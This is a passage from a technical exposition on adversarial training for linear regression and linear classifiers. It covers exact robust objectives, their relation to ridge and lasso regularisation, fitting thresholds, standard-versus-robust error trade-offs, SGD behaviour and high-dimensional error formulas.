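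Other distances give the adversary different powers. If the limit applies to the average movement instead of to each example, an adversary can leave 99 of every 100 inputs unchanged and move the other by 100ε. That may be a good description of a population that has drifted, but an attacker who faces the same limit on every input cannot do it.

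## Linear regression: adversarial training written as a penalty on the coefficients

In linear regression, the inner maximisation can be solved exactly, without a search. The model predicts x·β, a weighted sum of the inputs x with coefficients β, and the loss is the squared error (y − x·β)². Standard error and robust error are therefore mean squared errors here, measured against the observed label y unless stated otherwise.

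Take one example with residual r = y − x·β. If the adversary adds δ to x, the residual becomes r − δ·β. As δ ranges over the ball of radius ε, δ·β takes every value from −ε‖β‖* to ε‖β‖*, where ‖β‖* is the dual norm of β. The adversary does most damage by pushing the residual further in the direction it already has, so the worst absolute residual is |r| + ε‖β‖*. Hence

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − (x + δ)·β)² = (|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖*)²,

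and adversarial training minimises

(1/n) Σ_i (|y_i − x_i·β| + ε‖β‖*)².

Suppose that β = (0.5, −0.3), the residual is 1 and the adversary can move each input by up to 0.1. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, which is 0.8 for this β, so the worst residual is 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08 and the squared loss rises from 1 to about 1.17.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derived the identity for ℓ2 perturbations. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) used it for general norms and proved a version for any convex loss, in which the worst perturbation is always at one of the two ends of the interval. The new objective is convex in β, so a standard solver can find its minimum.

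### How this differs from ridge regression and the lasso

Ridge regression and the lasso are the two standard ways to keep regression coefficients small. Ridge regression adds λ‖β‖2² to the mean squared residual, and the lasso adds λ‖β‖1, which tends to set some coefficients exactly to zero. Multiplying out the adversarial objective gives something similar but with an extra term:

(1/n) Σ r_i² + 2ε‖β‖* · (1/n) Σ |r_i| + ε²‖β‖*².

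The middle term multiplies the size of the coefficients by the average absolute residual, so it penalises large coefficients more when the fit is poor. A separate penalty would be the same for a given β however well the model fits.

The middle term also changes the behaviour close to a perfect fit. In ridge regression, a small residual r adds only r² to the objective, which is negligible next to the reduction in the penalty from slightly smaller coefficients, so ridge regression always fits the training data slightly less accurately than it could. In the adversarial objective, the middle term adds an amount proportional to |r|, which exceeds the reduction in the penalty when the radius is small enough.

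If every label is multiplied by ten, adversarial training with the same radius returns coefficients ten times larger. The lasso does this only if its penalty is also multiplied by ten. A learner can therefore set the training radius without knowing the noise level, but needs to know it to set the lasso penalty.

### From exact fit to zero coefficients

The smallest possible dataset already shows an abrupt change. Take one example with y = 1 and ‖x‖2 = 1, and an ℓ2 adversary. Any part of β at right angles to x adds to the norm without improving the fit, so the best β is a multiple ax. The square root of the objective is then

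|1 − a| + ε|a|,

which equals 1 − (1 − ε)a for a between 0 and 1. If ε is below 1, this falls as a grows, and the minimum is at a = 1, where the model fits the example exactly. If ε is above 1, the minimum is at a = 0. At ε = 1 every value in between ties, so the solution jumps from a perfect fit to no fit at all. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which slides smoothly towards zero.

With two examples there is also an intermediate regime. Let the inputs be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with labels 1 and 3, and let the adversary move each coordinate by up to ε. Minimising the objective gives these coefficients:

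| Training radius | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | (1, 3, 0) |
| just above 0.5 | about (0, 2, 0) |
| 0.6 | (0, 1.15, 0) |
| 0.7 | (0, 0.34, 0) |
| 0.75 or more | (0, 0, 0) |

Reducing either nonzero coefficient of the exact fit, (1, 3, 0), by a small amount t adds t to one residual but subtracts εt from the adversary's contribution to both. The reduction lowers the adversarial training loss once 2ε exceeds 1. The lasso solution is (1 − λ, 3 − λ, 0) for λ up to 1, so it leaves the exact fit as soon as λ is positive. Adversarial training skips the solutions between (1, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The lasso reaches (0, 2, 0) at λ = 1, and from there the two methods pass through the same solutions.

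Ribeiro and colleagues found formulas for both thresholds. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. For the lower threshold, they assume that there are more coefficients than examples and that the rows of X are linearly independent, so many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. Among these, the minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest dual norm, N. Let α̂ maximise α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. By duality the maximum is N, and α̂_i is the rate at which the norm could fall if the model were allowed an error on example i. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial training problem exactly when

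0 < ε ≤ 1/(n · max_i |α̂_i|).

A short argument shows why such a radius is small enough. For any β with residuals r_i, the constraint on α̂ gives ‖β‖* ≥ α̂·Xβ = N − Σ α̂_i r_i. The average of the worst-case residuals |r_i| + ε‖β‖* is therefore at least

εN + Σ_i (1/n − ε|α̂_i|) |r_i|.

Below the threshold, none of the brackets is negative, so this average is at least εN. The mean of the squares is never less than the square of the mean, so the objective is at least ε²N². The minimum-norm interpolator attains that value. In the two-example case, α̂ has one entry per example and equals (1, 1), which gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table.

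At the other extreme, all coefficients are zero exactly when

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖1,

where the numerator uses the adversary's norm. To see this, start from β = 0 and move a small distance. To first order the objective changes by (2/n)(ε‖β‖*‖y‖1 − (Xᵀy)·β). The largest value of (Xᵀy)·β for coefficients of dual norm 1 is ‖Xᵀy‖, so above the threshold no direction lowers the objective. This result does not require more coefficients than examples.

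Adversarial training also jumps to an exact fit in larger problems. Ribeiro and colleagues generated 60 training examples with 200 Gaussian features and plotted the training error against the radius. The error under adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while the errors of ridge regression and the lasso only approached zero as their penalties vanished.

### Between the thresholds

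Ribeiro and colleagues followed the coefficients as the radius changed on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten baseline measurements each. The path under ℓ∞ adversarial training was almost indistinguishable from the lasso's, including the coefficients that were exactly zero. The ℓ2 path resembled that of ridge regression over much of its length. However, an earlier paper, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022), reported that all the ℓ2 coefficients collapsed to zero near a radius of 0.3, whereas ridge coefficients decay gradually and reach zero only in the limit as the penalty grows.

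The resemblance is exact if every label is positive, each feature averages zero over the training set, and the coefficients are small enough that |x_i·β| never exceeds y_i. Every residual is then positive or zero, and the average absolute residual equals the average label ȳ. The middle term becomes 2εȳ‖β‖*, so the objective is the mean squared residual plus an ordinary penalty on the norm. Its solution matches a lasso solution under ℓ∞ perturbations and a ridge solution under ℓ2 perturbations, for some value of λ. When labels take both signs, the correspondence is only approximate and requires inputs distributed symmetrically around zero.

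The square-root lasso is an even closer relative. It minimises the root mean squared residual plus λ‖β‖1. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, placed it in the same family as adversarial training by giving the adversary a shared budget. The adversary moves example i by t_i, and the average of t_i^p may not exceed ε^p, for some p between 2 and infinity. The objective becomes

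max over permitted t of (1/n) Σ_i (|r_i| + t_i‖β‖*)².

As p tends to infinity, this budget becomes a separate limit of ε on every example, which is adversarial training. At p = 2, the adversary does best by making each t_i proportional to |r_i|, and the maximum is (root mean squared residual + ε‖β‖*)². With ℓ∞ perturbations, this maximum has the same minimiser as the square-root lasso. The square-root lasso therefore protects against an adversary who most strongly perturbs the examples that the model already fits worst.

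Stefansson and colleagues extended both thresholds to the whole family. For every p above 2, exact fit ends at the same radius as in adversarial training, and at p = 2 it usually lasts to a larger radius. They also corrected for cases where several vectors α̂ attain the maximum. The right choice is then the one whose largest entry is smallest.

### Robust test error of the interpolator

Since the minimum-norm interpolator solves an adversarial training problem, one might expect it to be robust at test time. Ribeiro and colleagues bound how much an attack can add to its error. Write ε̄ for the lower threshold, R_std and R_rob for the expected squared errors on new data, and R̂_rob for the average worst-case loss on the training set. Then

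√R_rob(ε_test) − √R_std ≤ (ε_test/ε̄) · √R̂_rob(ε̄).

A learner can compute the right-hand side from the training data. In the two-example case, the interpolator has an ℓ1 norm of 4 and the threshold is 0.5, so the square root of its robust training error at the threshold is 2. Under the bound, an attack with a test radius of 0.1 adds at most 0.4 to the root mean squared error.

Because the interpolator has no residuals on the training set, its robust training error at radius ε̄ is (ε̄‖β̂‖*)². The threshold therefore cancels, and the right-hand side of the bound is ε_test‖β̂‖*. The same limit holds for any coefficients, because an attack can move a linear prediction by at most that amount. A large threshold is therefore evidence of robustness only if the norm is also small. The bound doesn't limit the standard error, which can be high when the interpolator has fitted noise.

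In experiments with a fixed number of examples, adding features often raised the threshold relative to the typical size of an input and made the interpolator more robust. On a wheat dataset in which genetic markers predict a plant trait, the tuned lasso and tuned ℓ∞ adversarial training clearly outperformed the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator with 1,000 markers. With many more markers, the three performed similarly.

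This benefit depends on using the right norm. A small ℓ2 norm does not protect against an ℓ∞ adversary, as in the earlier 10,000-pixel picture. For the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator under ℓ∞ attack, Ribeiro and colleagues obtain a bound that grows with the square root of the number of features.

### The robust target with unlimited data

The coefficients that adversarial training approaches as data accumulate are generally different from those that generated the labels. Suppose y = x·β0 + ξ, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables and ξ is normal noise with variance σ². For any β, the residual is normal with mean zero and variance

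s² = σ² + ‖β − β0‖2²,

which is also the standard error. The average absolute value of such a residual is s√(2/π). Under an ℓ2 adversary of radius ε, the expanded objective therefore becomes

R_rob(β) = s² + 2√(2/π) · ε s‖β‖2 + ε²‖β‖2².

Both errors depend only on the length of β and its distance from β0. Among vectors of a given length, the one nearest to β0 has the same direction as β0, so the best β is always a scaled-down copy, cβ0. With ‖β0‖2 = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the errors are as follows.

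| Fraction c of β0 | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The robust error is lowest at c ≈ 0.52. Under attack, the true coefficients do worse than a model that always predicts zero. As the radius grows, the optimal c reaches zero at a radius of about 0.89, which is the limit of ‖Xᵀy‖2/‖y‖1 for this distribution as the sample size grows.

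When the variances of the inputs differ, shrinkage is uneven. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, showed that for Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Σ the robust target has the form

β_rob = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σβ0,

where λ depends on the radius, Σ and β0. This is what ridge regression with penalty λ would return with unlimited data. If λ = 0.1, a coefficient along a direction of variance 1 keeps 91% of its value, and one along a direction of variance 0.1 keeps half. The low-variance direction contributes less to accurate prediction but gives the adversary just as much leverage per unit of coefficient.

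Xing and colleagues derived this formula for error measured against the true function x·β0, so σ² drops out of s², and s is zero when β = β0. With standard normal inputs, the true coefficients then remain optimal up to a radius of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and zero coefficients are optimal from √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 upwards. At radius 0.5, the true coefficients have a robust error of 0.25, and shrinking them to 0.52 of their length would double it to about 0.50.

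The two answers differ because an adversary who sees the label can choose a perturbation that adds to the noise, and smaller coefficients reduce the combined error. If the adversary cannot know the noise in a future label, the shrinkage to 0.52 protects against an attack the adversary cannot carry out.

### The trade-off between standard and robust error

When error is measured against the observed label, the table shows a trade-off between standard and robust error. Moving from c = 1 to c = 0.9 raises the standard error by 0.01 and lowers the robust error by about 0.11. The robust error initially falls much more than the standard error rises because the standard error is flat at its minimum, while the adversary's contribution falls in proportion to the length of β. Each further reduction in c raises the standard error more and lowers the robust error less, until the robust error reaches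 its minimum at c ≈ 0.52.

The coefficients between these two points form the Pareto frontier, where lowering one error raises the other. Javanmard and colleagues computed the frontier by minimising a weighted sum of the two errors for every possible weight. It limits any linear model, regardless of data or computing power. A model off the frontier can lower both errors, for example by moving from c = 0.25 to c = 0.52. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) studied the same question for general norms and showed that, for any attack strength, there is a level of standard error above which a model can become more robust without losing accuracy; in the table, that level is 1.23.

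With unlimited data per coefficient, adversarial training can reach every point on the frontier by varying the training radius while the test radius stays fixed. A training radius of 0.5 gives c ≈ 0.52, a radius of about 0.28 gives c = 0.75, and standard training gives c = 1. The training radius sets the balance between the two errors, so a learner who cares about both may reasonably train with a smaller radius than the adversary's.

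To study the more complicated case of limited data, Javanmard and colleagues let the number of examples n and the number of coefficients p grow together at a fixed ratio. They replaced the original problem, which involves a random n-by-p data matrix, with a simpler one involving two random vectors, and then reduced that to an optimisation over five numbers. The solution gives the exact limits of both errors, and simulations with 1,000 coefficients agreed closely with it.

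When there were fewer examples than coefficients, moderately increasing the training radius lowered the standard error and made the model more robust. With ten examples per coefficient, the standard error stayed nearly flat at first and then rose as the radius increased. Shrinkage removes some of the error that comes from fitting noise. There is less of this error to remove as data accumulate, so the error added by moving away from β0 dominates. Adversarial training can therefore reduce both standard and robust error when the training sample is small, even if the two objectives conflict at the population level.

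The analysis also showed double descent, a pattern in which test error rises to a peak as the number of coefficients approaches the number of examples, then falls as more coefficients are added. A larger training radius moved the peak to models with more coefficients per example.

### Stochastic gradient descent on the robust objective

Most learners would minimise this objective by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the coefficients after each example or small batch. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, described how SGD behaves when inputs are Gaussian, the number of coefficients is large, and each step uses a new example and computes the worst perturbation exactly. Because no example appears twice, the analysis separates the effects of optimisation from those of overfitting.

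The average step follows from the formula for the robust error. Let q = ‖β‖2/s, the length of the coefficients divided by the root mean squared residual. Halving the robust error, to remove a factor of two, and differentiating gives

(1 + √(2/π) εq) · (g + λ_eff β),

where g is the gradient of half the standard error and

λ_eff = (ε² + √(2/π) ε/q) / (1 + √(2/π) εq).

A step of SGD on the robust objective is therefore, on average, a step of ridge regression with penalty λ_eff and a learning rate larger by the factor in front. When the coefficients are small relative to the residuals, q is small, so the penalty is strong and the effective learning rate is close to the chosen one. As the fit improves and q rises, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate grows.

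In the example with radius 0.5, SGD at the true coefficients has an effective penalty of 0.46 and a learning rate 1.40 times the nominal rate. At the robust target, the penalty is 0.93 and the learning rate is 1.19 times the nominal rate. A fixed ridge penalty of 0.93 would shrink β0 by a factor of 1/(1 + 0.93) ≈ 0.52, so the two methods have the same optimum but take different paths to it.

The random part of each step matches ridge regression less closely. Sabelli compared SGD on the robust objective with SGD on least squares using the adaptive rate and penalty, and proved that over any fixed period their errors differ by at most a constant times ε², where the constant does not grow with the number of coefficients. In simulations the two curves were very close.

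If q converges during training, the coefficients approach a ridge solution whose penalty is the limiting value of λ_eff. Simulations suggest that q does converge, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it. As the learning rate tends to zero, the limit becomes the robust target of Xing and colleagues, with the same thresholds when the labels have no noise.

A constant learning rate causes a difficulty in adversarial training that it does not cause in ordinary least squares with noiseless labels. In ordinary least squares with such labels, the true coefficients fit every example exactly, so the gradient from each example is zero there. The steps therefore shrink as the coefficients approach this optimum, and any constant learning rate below a fixed limit brings them steadily closer to it.

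Under adversarial training, the worst-case error on an individual example is generally not zero even at the optimum. The gradients from different examples average to zero there, but a step on a single example moves the coefficients away. Sabelli showed that the largest learning rate that guarantees progress towards the optimum falls to zero as the coefficients approach it, so no constant rate guarantees a steady approach. SGD with a small constant rate can still come close and then fluctuate, as it does in ordinary least squares with noisy labels.

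Sabelli also compared two idealised schedules for lowering the rate, which require knowledge a real learner lacks. At each step, the Polyak step size reduces the distance to the optimum as much as possible, while exact line search does the same for the robust error. The two performed similarly when all input directions had nearly equal variance, but when the variances were very unequal, line search could take much smaller steps and progress more slowly. A larger radius reduced this difference because the stronger effective ridge penalty makes the directions more alike.

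## Linear classifiers: exact formulas for the robust test error

As in the 101-coordinate example, an adversary lowers every margin of a linear classifier by ε times the dual norm of the weights. For a loss ℓ that decreases with the margin, adversarial training therefore minimises

Σ_i ℓ( y_i w·x_i/√d − ε‖w‖*/√d ) + λ r(w).

Here d is the number of input coordinates, the factor √d keeps the scores from growing with d, and r is a regulariser, such as the sum of squared weights, with strength λ. With the logistic loss, the minimiser ŵ has no explicit formula, and it depends on the random training set. But when n and d are both large, nearly every training set leads to the same robust error, and one can calculate it.

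### Letting the dimension and the sample size grow together

Classical statistics keeps d fixed and lets n grow. The fitted weights then approach the population minimiser, and the generalisation gap disappears. In the proportional limit, which Javanmard and colleagues used for regression, n and d both grow while n/d stays fixed, say at two examples per coordinate. Because the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, overfitting persists in the limit. The individual weights stay random, but averages over them converge to fixed values.

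Vilucchio and colleagues analysed a model in which the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The label is the sign of w*·x/√d + τz, where z is standard normal noise and w* is the vector of true weights, scaled here to have a mean square of 1. An ℓ∞ adversary with a fixed limit per coordinate would defeat a typical classifier as d grew, as in the 10,000-pixel picture, so for ℓ∞ attacks ε denotes √d times the limit per coordinate. In 1,000 dimensions, ε = 0.2 lets the adversary move each coordinate by up to about 0.006.

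Three averages determine the robust error:

- the overlap with the true weights, m = w*·ŵ/d
- the squared length per coordinate, q = ‖ŵ‖2²/d
- the dual-norm average, P = (1/d) Σ_j |ŵ_j|^s, where ℓs is the dual norm (s = 1 for ℓ∞ attacks and s = 2 for ℓ2 attacks)

The training radius, loss, regulariser and sample size affect the test errors only by changing m, q and P. This is because, for fixed ŵ and a new Gaussian input, the true and fitted scores are jointly normal with variances 1 and q and covariance m, and the adversary can shift the fitted score by εP^(1/s).

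### What Gordon's min-max theorem contributes

The hard part is finding m, q and P, since ŵ depends on an n-by-d matrix X of random inputs. One can rewrite the training problem as a minimum over w and a maximum over a vector u with one entry per example, so that X appears only in the term u·Xw. Gordon's theorem, from 1988, compares this with an easier problem in which that term becomes

‖w‖2 g·u + ‖u‖2 h·w,

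where g and h are random vectors with n and d independent standard normal entries. If the optimal value of the easier problem is unlikely to fall below some level, the same is true of the original. For convex problems such as this one, a later extension of the theorem gives the matching upper bound. The two optimal values therefore have the same limit.

To locate the minimiser as well, we restrict w to vectors whose overlap differs from the predicted m. If this raises the minimum of the easier problem, the minimiser of the original problem cannot be one of those vectors.

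With the matrix gone, the problem splits into separate problems for each coordinate. In the limit, the fitted weight for coordinate j behaves like the minimiser of

½V̂ ( w − (m̂w*_j + √q̂ ξ_j)/V̂ )² + λ|w|^r + P̂|w|^s,

where ξ_j is standard normal and r is the exponent of the regulariser. So each fitted weight is a noisy version of the true one, shrunk by two penalties. The first penalty is the one the learner chose. The second comes from adversarial training, and the data determine its strength P̂. For ℓ∞ perturbations it is a lasso penalty, so small weights again become exactly zero.

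The constants m̂, q̂, V̂ and P̂, together with m, q, P and a new quantity V, solve a system of eight equations. Four of the equations depend on the loss and the label noise, and the other four on the regulariser and the dual norm. The system has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it quickly by iteration.

### Reading the formulas

Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change any predictions, so only two ratios matter:

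c = m / √((1 + τ²)q) and κ = P^(1/s) / √q.

The alignment c is the correlation between the fitted score and the noisy score that determines the label. The ratio κ compares the dual norm of the weights with their length. In these terms, the formulas of Vilucchio and colleagues become

R_std = arccos(c)/π

R_bdy = 2 ∫ from 0 to εκ of Φ( cν/√(1 − c²) ) φ(ν) dν,

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of a standard normal variable. The variable ν is the distance of the fitted score from zero, in standard deviations. The factor Φ(cν/√(1 − c²)) is the probability that the classifier is right at that distance, and εκ is the greatest distance at which the adversary can still reverse the prediction. Some values are as follows.

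| Alignment c | Reach εκ | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20.5% | 8.8% | 29.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 14.4% | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 20.5% | 18.7% | 39.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 14.4% | 20.3% | 34.7% |

Doubling the reach roughly doubles the boundary error. Better alignment lowers the standard error but slightly raises the boundary error, because the classifier gets more of the inputs near its boundary right and the adversary can spoil those answers. (A remark in the paper by Vilucchio and colleagues has both directions the wrong way round.)

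The sum of the two errors always falls as alignment improves at a fixed reach, since

R_rob = 1 − 2 ∫ from εκ to ∞ of Φ( cν/√(1 − c²) ) φ(ν) dν,

and the integrand grows with c. Standard and robust error can therefore conflict only if the better-aligned classifier also has a larger κ.

Under ℓ2 attacks on these inputs, κ equals 1 for any weights, so the classifier with the best alignment has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error. Under ℓ∞ attacks, κ is the average absolute weight divided by the root mean square weight. It equals 1 when all weights have the same size and about 0.80 when they are normally distributed. It falls to 0.1 when only 1% of the weights are nonzero and those are equal in size, so ℓ∞ attacks are much weaker against classifiers that use few coordinates.

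### From two Gaussian classes to structured inputs

Two groups derived the first exact results of this kind for classification at about the same time. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) covers two data models, one with labels generated from a linear score and one with inputs drawn from two Gaussian classes. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) covers two Gaussian classes under general ℓp attacks. For given weights, the robust error for two Gaussian classes follows from the formula used earlier for the 101-coordinate example. The papers' new contribution was to compute the overlap, length and dual norm of the weights that adversarial training returns.

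Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also found a sharp threshold in n/d, the number of training examples per coordinate. Below the threshold, some linear classifier almost certainly classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation, and above it almost certainly none does. A stronger adversary lowers the threshold. For ℓ2 perturbations, with class means at distance 1 from the origin and unit variance in every direction, their formula puts the threshold at about 3.7 without an adversary and about 1.5 at a perturbation radius of 0.5.

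The effect of adversarial training depends on whether the data are above or below the threshold. Below it, the training loss can approach zero, and gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest worst-case margin. An ℓ2 adversary reduces the margins of all classifiers of the same length equally, so adversarial training converges to the same direction as standard training and gives the same standard error. With ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbations, the direction changes, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that the standard error rises.

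Above the threshold, ℓ2 adversarial training lowered standard error, while ℓ∞ adversarial training lowered it up to some radius and then raised it. As the training radius grows with n/d fixed, the data can pass from one regime to the other. As a result, standard accuracy fell, rose and fell again in an ℓ∞ example.

Taheri and colleagues treated the training and test radii as separate parameters. Their predictions closely matched simulations in 200 dimensions, averaged over 20 runs. Both errors fell as n/d increased, with a second sharp drop just past the separability threshold, whereas the corresponding regression problem shows double descent. For ℓ2 attacks of radius at most 1, with class means at distance 1 from the origin, they proved that any training radius from 0 to 1 leads to the lowest attainable robust error as n/d goes to infinity.

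The training radius stops mattering only when all directions in the data are alike. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, proved a similar result for labels generated from a linear score. With a single type of feature, the robust errors of standard and adversarial training differ by at most a constant times d/n. This is because κ is fixed in the formulas above, so only alignment matters, and abundant data give good alignment without adversarial training.

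Tanner and colleagues then divided the input coordinates into blocks with different variances and different exposure to attack. Here κ measures how far the adversary can move the fitted score relative to the score's standard deviation on unaltered inputs, so it depends on which blocks the classifier relies on. In one experiment, two blocks were equally useful for prediction but differed in robustness. Putting more of the training perturbation on the fragile block raised the standard error and lowered the boundary error, even with abundant data, so the robust error could rise or fall. Spreading the perturbation evenly worked well because it already affects the fragile features most.

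When the adversary mainly attacked directions nearly orthogonal to the true weights, a large enough training radius eliminated the boundary error. Defending against this attack does not reduce accuracy, because those directions carry no information about the label and the classifier can ignore them. When the attack concentrated on the direction of the true weights, there was a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and the robust error was lowest at an intermediate training radius.

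Tanner and colleagues also checked whether adversarial training is equivalent to ℓ2 regularisation. After they tuned λ to minimise the standard error, that error still varied with the training radius. For small radii, they approximated adversarial training by standard training with two penalties, one proportional to a norm of the weights and the other to its square. The squared loss produces the same two terms in regression.

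### Which regulariser to use

Vilucchio and colleagues compared ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 regularisation under ℓ∞ perturbations, with the logistic loss, noiseless labels and ε = 0.2. They tuned the regularisation strength λ separately for each regulariser. They also checked the theory against simulations with d = 1,000 and ten random seeds, varying n to change n/d.

When data were scarce, ℓ1 regularisation gave the lowest robust error because it reduced the boundary error. As n/d goes to zero, the boundary error vanishes under ℓ1 regularisation but approaches a positive constant under the other regularisers. ℓ1 regularisation directly penalises the dual norm of the weights, which determines how much a perturbation can change the classifier's output.

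The gain in that limit is small in absolute terms. A classifier with no alignment has a robust error of Φ(εκ), which is about 56% for normally distributed weights at ε = 0.2 and 50% when κ is close to zero, so neither classifier is useful. The comparison matters more at moderate sample sizes, where ℓ1 regularisation beat ℓ2 when the radius was large and data were scarce, but not in every setting.

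With one training example per coordinate, Vilucchio and colleagues also varied the exponent r in the regulariser Σ|w_j|^r. The best exponent was 2 without an adversary and fell smoothly towards 1 as the attack radius grew, so at intermediate radii an exponent between 1 and 2 gave a lower robust error than either ℓ1 or ℓ2 regularisation. The best exponent also approached that of the dual norm for other attack norms as the radius grew. Fixing λ at a small value instead of tuning it did not change this pattern.

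The same principle applies when the adversary can move some coordinates more easily than others. In an experiment with two equal blocks of coordinates, the best regulariser penalised weights more heavily in the block that was easier to attack, and its advantage grew with the attack radius. A bound on the robust generalisation gap also supports using the dual norm.

These results are relevant even to training without an explicit regulariser. Unregularised gradient descent behaves like ℓ2 regularisation that weakens as training continues, and other algorithms correspond to other norms. The choice of algorithm can therefore introduce a regulariser unsuited to the attack.

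### Perturbations that leave the true score unchanged

The robust error counts an attack as successful even if it moves the input across the true boundary. In the noiseless model under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.2, the true classifier itself has a robust error of 2Φ(0.2) − 1, or about 16%, all from such attacks. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) separates these attacks from real failures of the fitted classifier.

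They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score w*·x unchanged, which means that the perturbation δ satisfies w*·δ = 0. The consistent robust error is the probability that the classifier is wrong after the worst such perturbation:

R_rob,con = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with w*·δ = 0 of 1{ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y} ],

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a wrong prediction ŷ and 0 otherwise. The consistent boundary error, R_bdy,con, counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before the perturbation. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, R_rob,con = R_std + R_bdy,con.

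A consistent attack on x exists exactly when

ε · min over ν of ‖ŵ − νw*‖* ≥ |ŵ·x|.

The minimum arises because subtracting a multiple of w* from ŵ does not change ŵ·δ when w*·δ = 0. The shift is therefore at most ε‖ŵ − νw*‖* for every ν, and by duality the adversary can reach the smallest of these bounds. Without the restriction w*·δ = 0, ‖ŵ‖* replaces the minimum in the condition.

With noiseless labels, the consistent robust error at radius ε therefore equals the ordinary robust error at a smaller radius. The smaller radius is ε times a factor, which is the minimum above divided by ‖ŵ‖*. For ℓ2 attacks on the isotropic Gaussian model, this factor equals √(1 − c²). At ε = 0.2, this gives the following errors.

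| Alignment c | Boundary error | Consistent boundary error | Robust error | Consistent robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.8% | 5.1% | 29.2% | 25.6% |
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 3.7% | 23.6% | 18.1% |

Here, better alignment lowers the consistent boundary error but raises the ordinary one, because of perturbations that change the true score. With perfect alignment, there are no consistent attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues accordingly found that the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary one as the training set grows.

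A classifier trained on finite data cannot align perfectly with the true weights when those weights come from a continuous distribution. Even the best possible estimator's standard test error shrinks only in proportion to d/n. In high dimensions, small misalignments are enough for an attack. With one training example per coordinate and standard training, an ℓ2 perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length, or 3% in 1,000 dimensions, could flip half the labels.

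Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the true label fixed, because an input can move towards the true boundary without crossing it. For noiseless labels, the error under label-preserving attacks is therefore at least the consistent robust error and at most the ordinary robust error.

### Overparameterisation

The distinction between these errors matters for whether adding parameters makes a classifier easier to attack. Experiments with neural networks disagree on this question. Vilucchio and colleagues studied a model in which d hidden coordinates determine the label and the learner observes p features. When p exceeds d, the first d features are noisy copies of the hidden coordinates and the rest are pure noise. The noise in each feature has variance 1/p, so adding features makes the copies less noisy but also adds irrelevant inputs. The adversary perturbs the hidden coordinates.

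They used robust training and tuned the training radius and regularisation strength at each p. The robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed nearly constant or rose slightly over the plotted range of p/n, while the consistent robust error fell. Since the consistent robust error is the sum of the standard error and the consistent boundary error, the standard error must have fallen by more than the consistent boundary error rose. Someone who measured only the boundary error would conclude that extra features are harmful, although the classifier makes fewer mistakes under consistent attacks.

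As p/n goes to infinity, the alignment falls to zero in proportion to √(d/p), because irrelevant features outweigh the useful ones. The standard error then rises towards 1/2, and the consistent robust error eventually starts to rise with it. The consistent boundary error eventually starts to fall, but only because the classifier gets fewer clean inputs right, which leaves fewer correct predictions for a perturbation to change.

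### From Gaussian inputs to real data

A fitted score is a sum of many small contributions, so it can be approximately normal even if the individual inputs are not. Several theorems prove versions of this for linear models in the proportional limit, where the errors often depend on the input distribution only through its means and covariances. In simulations, Taheri and colleagues found that their predictions also held for some non-Gaussian inputs with light tails. The normal approximation should be less reliable when a classifier depends on a few coordinates, which ℓ1 regularisation encourages.

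The results depend strongly on the covariances. In the isotropic models with ℓ2 attacks, abundant data make adversarial training unnecessary, but this does not hold for data with strong and weak features, such as the 101-coordinate example. Images also have directions of very unequal variance. Tanner and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST behaved similarly to their block model. Spreading the training perturbation evenly was effective, and so was concentrating it on low-variance directions.

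Testing the results on consistent attacks is harder, because nobody knows the true score of a photograph. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore fitted a linear classifier to random features of images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and treated its outputs as the true labels. The consistent boundary error rose with overparameterisation, as in the Gaussian model, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of examples.

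They also replaced the linear classifier with a two-layer neural network while keeping the Gaussian hidden-coordinate data. As the number of features grew from 1,000 to 16,000, the robust error and the consistent boundary error rose and the consistent robust error fell, as the linear theory predicts over a moderate range. The theory covers only networks whose first layer stays fixed at random values, so it does not describe how adversarial training changes the features a network learns.

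## Bounds on the gap between robust training error and robust test error

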